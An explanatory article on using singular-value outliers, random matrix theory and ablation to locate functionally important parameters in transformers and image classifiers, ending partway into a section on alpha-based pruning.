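# Weight-spectrum outliers and ablation for locating functionally important parameters in neural networks

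## Weight matrices, singular values and ablation

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the outputs fit the training data. Because nobody chooses the final values and a large language model has billions of them, it is hard to tell from the numbers alone which ones the model depends on.

One way to look for functionally important parameters is to search for statistical outliers in the weights. Most weights belong to rectangular tables called weight matrices, and training makes some features of these matrices far larger than they would be if the weights were random. Researchers guess that these outliers mark the important parameters, then delete them and measure how much the model's performance drops. The results are harder to interpret than they look, particularly when the aim is to show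 that a model cannot do something.

### The matrices of a transformer

A weight matrix $W$ turns a list of numbers, the vector $x$, into another list, $Wx$. Each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers, where $W_{ij}$ is the weight on input $j$ in the sum for output $i$.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block adds its output to its input vectors, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. A block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

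Attention uses four matrices, which Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) call query ($W_Q$), key ($W_K$), value ($W_V$) and attention output ($W_O$) in *Small Singular Values Matter*. For a token with vector $x_t$, the block computes a query $W_Q x_t$. For every token $x_s$ it may attend to, it computes a key $W_K x_s$ and a value $W_V x_s$. The dot product of query and key, divided by a constant, is the score for that pair of tokens, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The block uses these weights to compute a weighted average of the values, and $W_O$ maps the result back to the residual stream. Several "heads" do this in parallel, each with its own slice of the matrices.

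The feed-forward part of a recent model has three matrices: gate, up and down. In the notation of *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), it computes

$$W_{\text{down}}\,[\,\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\,].$$

SiLU is a smooth function that barely changes large positive numbers and maps large negative ones close to zero, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gate projection therefore controls how much of each number from the up projection reaches the down projection. According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), this form is standard in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. Older models such as BERT have no gate, only an up and a down projection with a non-linear function between them.

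For a sense of scale, take the smallest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Llama 3 8B has 32 blocks, a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, and a feed-forward width of 14,336. Its 32 query heads share 8 key-value heads, an economy known as grouped-query attention, which makes the key and value matrices smaller than the others. The shapes follow from these figures:

| Matrix | What it contributes | Outputs × inputs |
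|---|---|---|
| Query | one side of the match between tokens | 4,096 × 4,096 |
| Key | the other side of the match | 1,024 × 4,096 |
| Value | the content that moves between tokens | 1,024 × 4,096 |
| Attention output | the way back to the residual stream | 4,096 × 4,096 |
| Gate | a factor for each hidden number | 14,336 × 4,096 |
| Up | the hidden numbers themselves | 14,336 × 4,096 |
| Down | the way back to the residual stream | 4,096 × 14,336 |

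That makes 224 matrices, and they hold just under 7 billion of the model's 8 billion parameters.

### Singular values

Any matrix, whatever its shape, has a singular value decomposition $W = USV^T$. The matrices $U$ and $V$ only rotate or reflect. All the stretching is in $S$, which has non-negative numbers on its diagonal, the singular values, in order from largest to smallest, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplied out, the decomposition is a sum of very simple maps:

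$$W = s_1 u_1 v_1^T + s_2 u_2 v_2^T + \dots$$

Each term takes the component of the input along $v_i$, multiplies it by $s_i$, and produces an output along $u_i$. The pair $(u_i, v_i)$ is a singular direction and $s_i$ is its strength. The set of singular values $s_i$ is the weight spectrum of the matrix.

A small case shows the mechanics:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} = 3\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + 1\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

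The singular values are 3 and 1. The input (1, 1) comes out as (3, 3), three times as long, and the input (1, −1) comes out unchanged. (Here $u_i$ and $v_i$ coincide because the matrix is symmetric. In a trained network they generally differ.)

If we set the 3 to zero and keep the second term, the matrix still maps (1, −1) to itself, but it maps (1, 1) to (0, 0). Any two inputs that differ only along (1, 1) now give the same output. A mixed input such as (1, 0), which used to give (2, 1), gives (0.5, −0.5). Changing this one singular value changes all four entries of the matrix. Staats and colleagues edit real models in the same way. They set a singular value in $S$ to zero, multiply the three matrices back together, and run the network with the edited matrix.

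The squares of the singular values add up to the squares of the entries, here 9 + 1 = 4 + 1 + 1 + 4. Researchers call that sum the energy of the matrix, so the first direction of the example holds 90% of it. Dropping the smallest singular values therefore changes a matrix least, so compression methods usually drop those. Whether it also changes the *network* least depends on the inputs. If every vector that reached this little matrix pointed along (1, −1), removing the singular value of 3 would leave the output unchanged, while removing the 1 would reduce the output to zero.

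Still, there is a reason to start with the largest singular values. Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, tracked the singular values of weight matrices in image, speech and language models during training and found that the largest grow disproportionately. A singular value well above the range expected for a random matrix is therefore plausibly a result of training.

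### Two things called outliers

The literature uses "outlier" in two senses, and Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) define both in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*. A *spectral outlier* is a singular value beyond the edge of the range that the Marchenko-Pastur law gives for a matrix of independent random entries. It belongs to a direction, which typically involves many weights at once, as in the example above. An *outlier weight* is a single entry of the matrix, which Dewage and colleagues flag if it is more than four standard deviations from zero. They also flag whole rows and columns whose length is unusual in the same sense.

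Neither kind need be rare. The average query matrix of Llama 3 8B has 1,535 spectral outliers among its 4,096 singular values by Dewage and colleagues' criterion. As for entries, a matrix of that size filled with Gaussian noise would have about 1,060 beyond four standard deviations by chance alone, and the paper itself warns that isolated ones mean little. Its ablation runs count 883,337 in the model's 32 query matrices, some 26 times the chance figure. (Another of its tables gives 49,133 outlier entries for the same matrices. That is almost exactly 32 times the average number of spectral outliers, so the table appears to list one kind of outlier under the other's name.)

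At the other extreme, an outlier can be a single weight. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing one parameter can destroy a model's ability to generate text. In Llama-7B, this parameter is the entry in row 3968 and column 7003 of the down projection in layer 2, according to a post by Apple, where the work originated. Removing thousands of other outlier weights, some of them larger, does only marginal harm. Researchers therefore also use "outlier" for a weight with an unusually large effect, which is hard to predict from the weight's size alone.

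The two senses overlap because a single extreme entry, which maps one input number to one output number, can produce an outlying singular value of its own. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of noise, an isolated entry must be about 64 standard deviations in size before its singular value separates from the rest. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes outlying singular values, or spikes, that arise this way. Randomly shuffling a matrix's entries can expose them, because it destroys the entries' arrangement but keeps their sizes. A spike that survives the shuffle therefore comes from a few huge entries rather than a pattern across many.

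### Ablation and importance

To ablate a part of a network is to delete it, or replace it with something uninformative, while leaving everything else as it was. The importance of the part is then the expected rise in loss, where the loss is the training measure of error. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define it as a difference between two averages, which in a plainer notation than theirs is

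$$I(A) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(M_{-A},x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(M,x)\big],$$

with $M$ the model, $M_{-A}$ the same model without part $A$, $L$ the loss on an input $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ the average over some distribution of inputs. They score both versions against the intact model's own predictions; others use the correct answers. Either way, the result is relative to the inputs. A direction that served only French text would have an importance near zero on English text. It also depends on what goes in the place of the missing part (a zero, an average, a value from another input), and the choice can change the answer a good deal.

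Outliers help narrow the search because measuring the importance of everything takes too many evaluations. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) note in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* that exact measurement requires one evaluation of the network per parameter, which is 8 billion evaluations for Llama 3 8B. Testing singular directions in the 224 matrices instead would take about 721,000 evaluations, each over enough text to give a stable average, and would still miss parts that matter only in combination. Molchanov and colleagues estimate importance from gradients, which measure how fast the loss changes as a weight changes.

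Picking outliers takes less computation because it uses size as a proxy for importance. The same paper casts doubt on this proxy, citing work from 1988 as the origin of the concern. It reports a clear gap between the weights that size-based pruning removes and the best single weights to remove. Outliers therefore still need to be ablated to test whether they are important.

### Measuring the damage

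For language models the usual measure is perplexity. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came. Perplexity is the exponential of that loss,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(\text{token}_n \mid \text{earlier tokens})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of a uniform choice among ten tokens. Lower is better, and there is no upper limit.

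The other common measure is accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark, which has to be compared with the score from blind guessing. HellaSwag (pick the likely continuation of a short scene) and MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) offer four answers, so guessing scores 25%. PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, offers two, so guessing scores 50%. When Dewage and colleagues removed every spectral outlier from the attention matrices of Mistral-7B, PIQA accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.8%. The model lost almost all of its ability on the task, even though its score fell by less than half.

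An ablation can also raise perplexity sharply while lowering accuracy much less, so a modest drop on a benchmark is weak evidence that the ablation was harmless. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the super weights of OLMo-7B, an open language model. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions, fell from 73.3% to 60.5%. They attribute the difference to how the test is scored. The model's answer is whichever of the four choices has the lowest perplexity, and that ranking can survive even when the model can no longer write fluently. The smaller OLMo-1B did badly on both measures, with ARC-Easy accuracy falling to 27.0%.

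### From outlier to function

Put together, the method has five steps:

1. Inspect the weights: compute the singular values of each matrix, or scan its entries.
2. Pick the outliers by some threshold.
3. Ablate them and measure the damage.
4. Ablate a matched control, meaning other parts equal in number, size or energy, and compare.
5. Infer what the outliers do for the model.

The fourth step matters because a network might collapse after *any* deletion of that size. Dewage and colleagues zeroed 112,458 outlier singular values in Mistral-7B, and all three benchmarks fell close to chance. Their control removed randomly chosen singular values from below the edge. In LLaMA-2-7B, removing as many of these as there were outliers lowered HellaSwag only from 76.0% to 71.0%, though MMLU fell from 45.8% to 32.9%. The contrast is only suggestive, because they report no such control for Mistral and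 because removing equal numbers of singular values can remove very different amounts of energy. In Mistral's query matrices, the outliers hold 87.5% of the energy. Dewage and colleagues conclude only that the outliers carry a "dominant" share of what the attention matrices learned, and they don't assign any particular ability to any particular direction.

The first step is useful to people who audit models for dangerous or hidden abilities because the weights are the same whatever the prompt. Ordinary testing can miss an ability that only an odd prompt brings out if nobody thinks of that prompt. Staats and colleagues say they locate critical components "solely by examining the trained weight matrices". Yu and colleagues' search for super weights does require running the model, but only once.

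Step three, however, does require data. Staats and colleagues measured the damage from ablation on a corpus of books, and Dewage and colleagues measured it on three multiple-choice tests. A direction that serves some ability outside those texts could stand out clearly in the spectrum and still appear to do nothing when ablated.

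## How random matrix theory separates learned structure from noise

To call a singular value an outlier, we need to know how large it could have been by chance. Developers initialize weight matrices with independent random numbers, and random matrix theory predicts the spectrum of such a matrix from its shape and the spread of its entries. After training, researchers look for departures from this prediction. Staats and colleagues call this a "zero information hypothesis" and treat agreement with the theory as evidence of randomness and departures as evidence of learning, but departures are much better evidence of learning than agreement is of randomness.

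### The Marchenko-Pastur law

Take a matrix with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, with $m \le n$ (otherwise transpose it, which leaves the singular values unchanged). Its entries are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. As the matrix grows, the histogram of its $m$ singular values settles into a fixed shape. Write $q = m/n$ and measure singular values in units of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. The density at $x$ is then

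$$P(x) = \frac{\sqrt{(x^2 - x_-^2)(x_+^2 - x^2)}}{\pi q x}, \qquad x_\pm = 1 \pm \sqrt{q},$$

between the edges $x_-$ and $x_+$, and zero outside them. This is the Marchenko-Pastur law, and the part of a spectrum between the edges is the bulk. In ordinary units the edges are at $\sigma(\sqrt{n} \pm \sqrt{m})$. The entries need not be Gaussian.

For an n × n noise matrix whose entries have standard deviation σ, the density of singular values is a quarter circle running from 0 to 2σ√n. If the weights of Llama 3 8B were pure noise, a 4,096 × 4,096 query matrix would have singular values between 0 and 128σ, and a 1,024 × 4,096 key matrix would have them between 32σ and 96σ. A singular value of 100σ is therefore within the noise range for the query matrix but an outlier in the key matrix. Only the key matrix can also have outliers below the bulk, because the query matrix's lower edge is zero.

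The edges are exact only in the limit of infinite matrix size. In a finite noise matrix, the largest singular value fluctuates around the upper edge, following the Tracy-Widom distribution. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) uses this distribution to raise the threshold so that the largest singular value of a pure noise matrix exceeds it about one time in ten. For a matrix the size of Llama's query matrix, this raises the threshold by less than 0.1%.

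### Estimating the noise

A much larger uncertainty comes from σ. Both edges are multiples of σ, but its value after training is unknown because training adds learned structure to the matrix and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, shrinks the initial weights.

One way to estimate the standard deviation of the noise, σ, is to use the standard deviation of all the entries. Staats and colleagues do this for transformers because some of Llama's matrices are strongly regularised. However, this counts the learned part as noise. If the learned directions hold three quarters of a matrix's energy, the standard deviation of the entries is 2σ. The calculated upper edge is then twice as high as it should be, and weaker outliers are mistaken for part of the bulk. In a key matrix, the lower edge also doubles, from 32σ to 64σ, so about half of the singular values of pure noise would fall below it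 and look like small outliers.

This choice also limits how many outliers a square matrix can have. It puts the upper edge at twice the root-mean-square singular value, and at most a quarter of the singular values can exceed that, because otherwise their squares would add up to more than the total for the whole matrix. For a query matrix of Llama 3 8B, the limit is 1,024. Dewage and colleagues counted 1,535 on average, so they must have placed the edge lower. An outlier count is hard to interpret without knowing how the noise was estimated.

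The alternative is to fit σ to the bulk alone. Nishikawa and colleagues compare two ways to do this. Bulk eigenvalue matching analysis (BEMA) matches the bulk of the observed spectrum to the values the law predicts. Gaussian broadening replaces each singular value with a narrow bell curve, adds the curves and fits the law to the smooth result. They tested both methods on three image classifiers whose spectra have no power-law tail. In the first layer of a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, BEMA identified 226 outliers among 1,024 singular values and Gaussian broadening identified 260. Across all the layers they tested, the two counts differed by at most 18%.

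The choice of threshold hardly matters for compression. When Nishikawa and colleagues kept only the outliers in every layer of LeNet, another small network, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76.3% with either threshold. The choice could matter more for locating a particular ability, because the two thresholds classify 34 directions in one layer differently. Those directions all lie close to the edge, where outliers are least reliable.

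### When a learned direction leaves an outlier

Suppose that training adds a single learned direction to a matrix of noise:

$$W = X + t\,u v^T.$$

Here $X$ is the noise, $u$ and $v$ are unit vectors, and $t$ is the strength of what the network learned. We observe only $W$. How large must $t$ be for the spectrum of $W$ to reveal the learned direction?

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, answered a closely related question about the covariance matrices of noisy data. They found a sharp threshold: below it, the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge of the bulk, and above it, the eigenvalue separates. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, derived the corresponding formulas for noise plus a few fixed directions. For a square matrix, in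 units where the upper edge of the noise is 2, they reduce to

$$s_1 \to \begin{cases} t + 1/t & \text{if } t > 1,\\ 2 & \text{if } t \le 1,\end{cases} \qquad (\tilde u \cdot u)^2 \to \begin{cases} 1 - 1/t^2 & \text{if } t > 1,\\ 0 & \text{if } t \le 1.\end{cases}$$

The largest singular value of $W$ is $s_1$, and its singular vector is $\tilde u$. The squared overlap $(\tilde u \cdot u)^2$ is 1 if the observed direction coincides with the learned one and 0 if the two are perpendicular. The same formula holds for $v$.

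| Learned strength $t$ | Largest singular value | Squared overlap | Learned strength left after deleting the largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.00 (no outlier) | 0 | 0.90 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 | 0.04 |

At $t = 3$ the outlier is easy to see, and its singular vector is about 19 degrees from the learned direction. At $t = 1.5$ the outlier is only 8% above the edge, and the angle is about 42 degrees. The learned direction is weaker here than the strongest noise direction, which has a singular value of 2, but it still produces an outlier because the noise adds to it. At $t = 0.9$ there is no outlier, and the direction with the largest singular value is unrelated to what the network learned.

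The last column follows from the other two formulas. An input along $v$ produces an output of size $t$ along $u$. The outlier accounts for $(t + 1/t)(1 - 1/t^2) = t - 1/t^3$ of this, so deleting it leaves $1/t^3$. At $t = 1.5$, a fifth of the learned strength remains, spread across directions that look like noise. Deleting an outlier close to the edge therefore removes only part of the structure that caused it, along with a good deal of noise.

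The network can still use a learned direction whose strength is below the threshold. If $t = 0.9$ in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the input is $v$, the output along $u$ is 0.9 plus noise with standard deviation 1/64, or about 0.016. A later layer that projects its input onto $u$ receives a very clean signal, and training may well produce such a layer because it adjusts the layers together. The threshold limits only what we can find in the spectrum without knowing $u$ and $v$ beforehand. A matrix whose spectrum has no outliers can therefore still contain many useful learned directions, each too weak to stand out.

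For a non-square matrix, the threshold falls to $q^{1/4}\sigma\sqrt{n}$. It is 64σ for a query matrix and about 45σ for a key matrix with the same noise.

Finite matrix size introduces little error into these formulas. When Nishikawa and colleagues added two directions, with strengths 3 and 2, to random matrices of sizes from 100 × 200 to 500 × 1,000, the average squared overlaps agreed with the theory to within about 0.001. A more serious problem is that the theory assumes that the number of learned directions stays fixed as the matrix grows and that their orientations are unrelated to the noise. Both assumptions may fail for a trained transformer. Over a thousand outliers is a large share of a matrix's 4,096 singular values, and training starts from the random weights, so what it adds may depend on them. A threshold probably still exists, but I would not trust the exact numbers for a large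 language model.

### Testing the singular vectors

The singular vectors provide a second test, which does not require an estimate of σ. The entries of a unit-length singular vector from a large random matrix follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of entries. Physicists call this the Porter-Thomas distribution. A learned vector might instead be concentrated on a few neurons.

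In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each singular vector of the weight matrices in image classifiers. The test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the vector's entries and that of the Gaussian. It yields a p-value, the probability that a random vector would deviate at least this much. Single p-values fluctuate a lot, so the researchers averaged them over 15 neighbouring singular values. Random vectors give averages of about 0.5.

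In a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10, the averages fell well below 0.5 only for the largest singular values. The same was true of AlexNet and VGG19, two much larger networks trained on ImageNet. A second measure, the inverse participation ratio $\sum_i v_i^4$, equals 1 for a vector with a single non-zero entry and about $3/m$ for a random one. It rose for the largest singular values, which was broadly consistent with the first measure.

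Thamm and colleagues also tested the gaps between neighbouring singular values. Singular values of a random matrix rarely lie very close together, and the distribution of the gaps (after rescaling to an average of one) is the same for many kinds of random matrix. In all 22 layers tested, the gaps were consistent with this distribution at the 5% significance level. Most of each spectrum therefore still looks random after training.

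The part of a matrix that looks random may still have been learned, as a counterexample from Thamm and colleagues shows. Suppose a student network learns to copy a teacher network whose weights are random. If it succeeds perfectly, its weights are random too, so every test in this section finds only noise, even though training determined all of them. Thamm and colleagues argue that the tests work for image classification because the rule the network learns from the images fits into a few strong directions, and they leave open how far this extends to other problems.

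Thamm and colleagues' experiments with "lazy" training show a milder version of the problem. They rescaled a network's output so that it could learn with only tiny changes to its weights. This network classified 50.4% of test images correctly, against 55.2% for an ordinary one and 10% for guessing. The spectrum of its second hidden layer stayed almost exactly on the Marchenko-Pastur curve, and the p-values of its singular vectors stayed around 0.5. But accuracy fell to 42.3% when they put the initial weights back into that layer, so training had made a useful change to it that neither the spectrum nor the singular vectors showed.

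One proposed method is to subtract the initial weights from the trained weights and analyse the difference. The difference matrix has a low-rank part that carries relevant information. This fits the threshold formula, since subtraction removes most of the noise and so raises $t$ relative to the noise that remains. But the method requires the initial weights, which an outside auditor may not have.

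### Filtering out false labels

If the bulk is noise, removing it should not harm the network and might even improve it. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022) tested this in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* by training networks on CIFAR-10 after shuffling some of the labels. A network can fit the wrong labels only by memorising them, while the correct labels follow a rule that also applies to new images.

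They first located the boundary between noise and learned structure in a network trained on correct labels. The singular vectors in its first hidden layer stopped looking random above a singular value of about 2.3, and 14.3% of them had singular values above that point. A Marchenko-Pastur fit put the edge of the bulk at about 2. The authors consider the two figures to be in agreement. The overlap formula also predicts a gap in this direction, because the vectors just above the edge still consist mostly of noise.

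The filter then has two steps:

1. Shrink the outliers to undo the inflation by noise. For a square matrix this means replacing an observed value $s$ with $(s + \sqrt{s^2 - 4})/2$, so that 3.33 becomes 3 and 2.17 becomes 1.5. Outliers near the edge shrink the most.
2. Set singular values to zero, starting with the smallest, and choose how many to remove by checking accuracy on 2,000 images kept aside for the purpose.

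With 40% of the labels shuffled, removing about 90% of the singular values improved accuracy on new images by up to 2.5% on its own. Adding the shrinkage step raised the largest improvement to 6%. With 20% of labels shuffled, the average gain from both steps was roughly 1%.

The method did not improve networks that Staats and colleagues trained for much longer than necessary. The researchers suspect that noise and information had mixed across the spectrum. VGG19, which was trained on ordinary ImageNet labels, also showed no improvement on the test images.

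The networks stored the false labels mostly in intermediate singular values, below those that hold the general rule. In one layer of a small convolutional network trained on correct labels, the researchers could remove about 90% of the singular values before training accuracy collapsed. When all the labels were random, accuracy dropped sharply once they had removed more than 30%. The singular vectors in this intermediate range passed the test for randomness, so the test classified them as noise even though the networks needed the memorised information they held to reproduce the training labels. A researcher looking for hidden abilities only in the largest outliers would have found the rule but missed the memorised exceptions.

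### Outliers in trained transformers

In their transformer study, Staats and colleagues examined three language models, BERT, Pythia (the 410-million-parameter version) and Llama 3.1 (the 8-billion-parameter version). In all three, the query matrices depart most clearly from the Marchenko-Pastur law and the attention output matrices stay closest to it, when averaged over all blocks. The researchers compare these two types directly, but key and value matrices also have clear outliers in the blocks they show. In Pythia, block 20 has many more large singular values than block 2, which they attribute to stronger training signals near the output.

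Outliers also appear below the bulk. BERT's up projection and Pythia's up and down projections have outliers at both ends of the spectrum. Llama's gate and up projections and its key and value matrices also have outliers below the bulk. All of these matrices are rectangular, so the bulk's lower edge is above zero. Training can push a singular value below that edge, which weakens the model's response to one input direction.

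Since Staats and colleagues took σ from all the entries, some of these small outliers could be the artefact described earlier, where an inflated estimate raises the lower edge into the noise. They have a separate check, however, which compares the weights with the data that flow through them. For each layer they collected the input vectors that arise when the model reads ordinary text, and computed the covariance matrix of these vectors. Its eigenvectors $f_j$ are the main directions along which the inputs vary. They then looked for the best match between each input-side singular vector $v_k$ of the weight matrix and any of these directions:

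$$O_k = \max_j \,(v_k \cdot f_j).$$

Two unrelated sets of directions in BERT's 768 dimensions would typically have a best match of around 0.12. In the up projection of BERT's block 10, the outliers at both ends had overlaps above 0.5, and the overlap dropped considerably inside the bulk. Llama's query matrix showed the same pattern for its large outliers. Pythia's attention output matrix in block 10 had no outliers and no notable overlap. An inflated σ can move the edge of the bulk but can't align a noise vector with the data, so many of the small outliers are probably real.

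Changes during Pythia's training support the same conclusion. At the start, the singular directions of the weight matrices did not overlap with the inputs. After 1,000 updates, the largest singular directions of every matrix type had begun to align with them. This overlap kept growing in the query, key and value matrices, but most of it later disappeared in the attention output matrix in block 10. In the down projection, the directions with the smallest singular values began to overlap with the inputs only late in training.

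The overlap shows that a direction is a product of training, but not what the model uses it for. Some alignment is expected from training itself. Each update to a weight matrix is a sum of terms $g x^T$, where $x$ is an input vector and $g$ describes how the output should change, so the updates point along common input directions. Like the damage from an ablation, the overlap depends on the text, which here came from books and Wikipedia articles.

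A weight matrix without outliers can still be essential to a network. Staats and colleagues trained a small image classifier whose first two layers stayed frozen at their random initial values, so these layers contained no learned structure. It reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.5% for a fully trained version. They then deleted 80% of the singular values from the first two layers of each network. The fully trained network kept an accuracy of about 50%, while the one with random layers fell to chance level. Its later layers had learned to rely on the details of the random weights, so the deletion made their input useless.

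## What a heavy-tailed spectrum says about a layer

The tests in the previous section look for singular values that stand apart from a random bulk. In many large networks, the spectrum instead thins out gradually, without a gap, and no Marchenko-Pastur curve fits it well. In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, Martin and Mahoney (2018) developed a theory of such spectra called heavy-tailed self-regularisation. They claim that how the large values thin out shows how well training has shaped a layer, and that this can be measured from the weights alone. If so, the same measurement might show which layers a model depends on.

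### From separate spikes to a continuous tail

Martin and Mahoney treat a trained weight matrix as noise plus learned signal and describe how its spectrum changes as the signal grows. They distinguish five phases and add a sixth for matrices that training has constrained too much.

| Phase | Spectrum | Learned signal |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | fits the Marchenko-Pastur law | absent, or too weak to show |
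| Bleeding-out | a few values just past the edge | moderate |
| Bulk+spikes | a few values far past the edge | strong, in a few directions |
| Bulk-decay | the edge blurs and a tail begins | complex, only partly in the spikes |
| Heavy-tailed | a power law fits better than the bulk curve | much larger than the noise |
| Rank-collapse | many values at or near zero | confined to very few directions |

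LeNet5, a digit classifier from the 1990s, is in the third phase. One of its layers has 500 eigenvalues (here, squared singular values up to a constant factor). The bulk ends at about 3.5, a thin shelf of values reaches 5, and separate spikes extend to about 25. By contrast, the spectrum of the first fully connected layer in AlexNet, the image classifier that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, has no visible edge. Martin and Mahoney found no Marchenko-Pastur curve that fit the spectrum of the second fully connected layer.

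They also moved a single small network through the five main phases by changing the batch size, the number of examples used for each weight update. As they reduced it from 500 to 2, the spectrum went from random-like to heavy-tailed and accuracy on new images rose.

### Fitting the exponent

In a power-law tail, the density of eigenvalues at $\lambda$ is proportional to $\lambda^{-\alpha}$. A smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. To estimate it, pick a cut-off $\lambda_{\text{cut}}$, take the $k$ eigenvalues above it, and compute

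$$\hat\alpha = 1 + \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{\text{cut}})}.$$

Suppose the cut-off is 1 and the eigenvalues above it are 1.5, 2, 3 and 6. Their logarithms add up to 3.99, so $\hat\alpha$ is 2.0. If the eigenvalues were 1.05, 1.1, 1.15 and 1.2, the sum would be 0.47 and $\hat\alpha$ would be 9.6. The formula returns a number whether or not the eigenvalues follow a power law, and eigenvalues clustered just above the cut-off give a large $\hat\alpha$.

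Martin and Mahoney fitted $\alpha$ to about a hundred layers of published vision and language models. More than 80% of the values fell between 2 and 4, and nearly all the rest were below 6. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) gives the rule that grew out of this work. Under that rule, well-trained layers have $\alpha$ between 2 and 6, a lower value indicates memorisation, and a higher one indicates too little learning. The range therefore began as a description of models that people had chosen to publish. Martin and Mahoney also warn that their estimator works reasonably well only between about 1.5 and 3.5, which excludes more than half of the range from 2 to 6.

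The two papers differ on whether a power law fits the eigenvalues well. Martin and Mahoney compared it with exponential, stretched exponential and log-normal curves, and a power law (sometimes truncated) always fitted best. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that power laws typically describe the eigenvalues poorly.

### Where the outliers begin

In LeNet5, any threshold in the gap between the shelf and the spikes gives the same outliers, but a continuous tail has no such gap. Martin and Mahoney set the noise level for AlexNet by eye, which determined the edge of the bulk.

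The exponent $\alpha$ determines how much the choice of threshold matters. In a power-law tail, the number of singular values above a threshold $s$ falls as $s^{-2(\alpha-1)}$. With $\alpha = 3$, raising the threshold by 10% removes about a third of the outliers. If the 1,535 spectral outliers in Llama 3 8B's average query matrix followed such a tail, the same increase would leave about 1,050. The two fitting methods in the previous section differed by less than this, but on networks without a power-law tail.

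The result of removing all the outliers from a heavy-tailed matrix depends on the cut-off the researcher chooses. Measuring the damage at many cut-offs would be more informative than using just one.

### How a tail can form

One possible cause is the noise in small-batch training, since each batch gives a slightly different gradient. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) reproduced the phases in a small AlexNet by shrinking the batch size from 1,000 to 5. But it set the learning rate, which scales each update, to 2 divided by the batch size, so the rate was 200 times larger at a batch size of 5 than at 1,000. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of noise and large steps.

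In *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*, Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2025) removed minibatch noise by training two-layer networks with the full dataset at every update, and still obtained heavy tails when the learning rate was large. A spike appeared first, and its interaction with the bulk later produced the tail.

On the first step, Adam, the most common training algorithm for transformers, rescales the gradient so that every weight moves by nearly the same amount, the learning rate $\eta$. If the gradient is mostly a single direction, the update is too, and its strength in an $h \times d$ matrix is $\eta\sqrt{hd}$, which can be large enough to make a spike. In a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix whose random entries have standard deviation 1, the noise edge is at about 63, and a direction needs a strength of about 32 to produce an outlier. A learning rate of 0.1 adds a direction of strength 100, which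 produces an outlier, but a learning rate of 0.01 adds one of strength 10, which is too weak.

Liu (2026), in *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics*, measured how long the tail takes to form after a spike appears, over 330 runs. Doubling the distance between the spike and the bulk shortened this time by a factor of about 1.5, and doubling the input width lengthened it by a factor of about 1.7. The fit explains roughly two thirds of the variation. Plain gradient descent never produced a tail, even in runs where it produced a spike. Liu also proved that Adam's update rule alone is not enough to produce a tail, because if every gradient points along the same direction, every update does too, and the spike never spreads.

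In experiments like these, the tail contains learned structure. *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) describes small networks that learn from a "teacher" with known features. After training, the space spanned by the 100 leading singular vectors had turned towards those features. Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020) point out in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* that a heavy tail may come either from correlations among the weights or, less interestingly, from very large individual weights. The shuffling test described earlier can help distinguish the two.

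### Using alpha to decide what to prune

The best practical evidence for $\alpha$ comes from pruning, which means setting weights to zero to make a model smaller. Many methods delete the same fraction of weights in every block. *AlphaPruning* (Lu, Zhou et al., 2024) instead averages $\alpha$ over the matrices in each block and deletes a fraction of the block's weights that rises linearly with that average.

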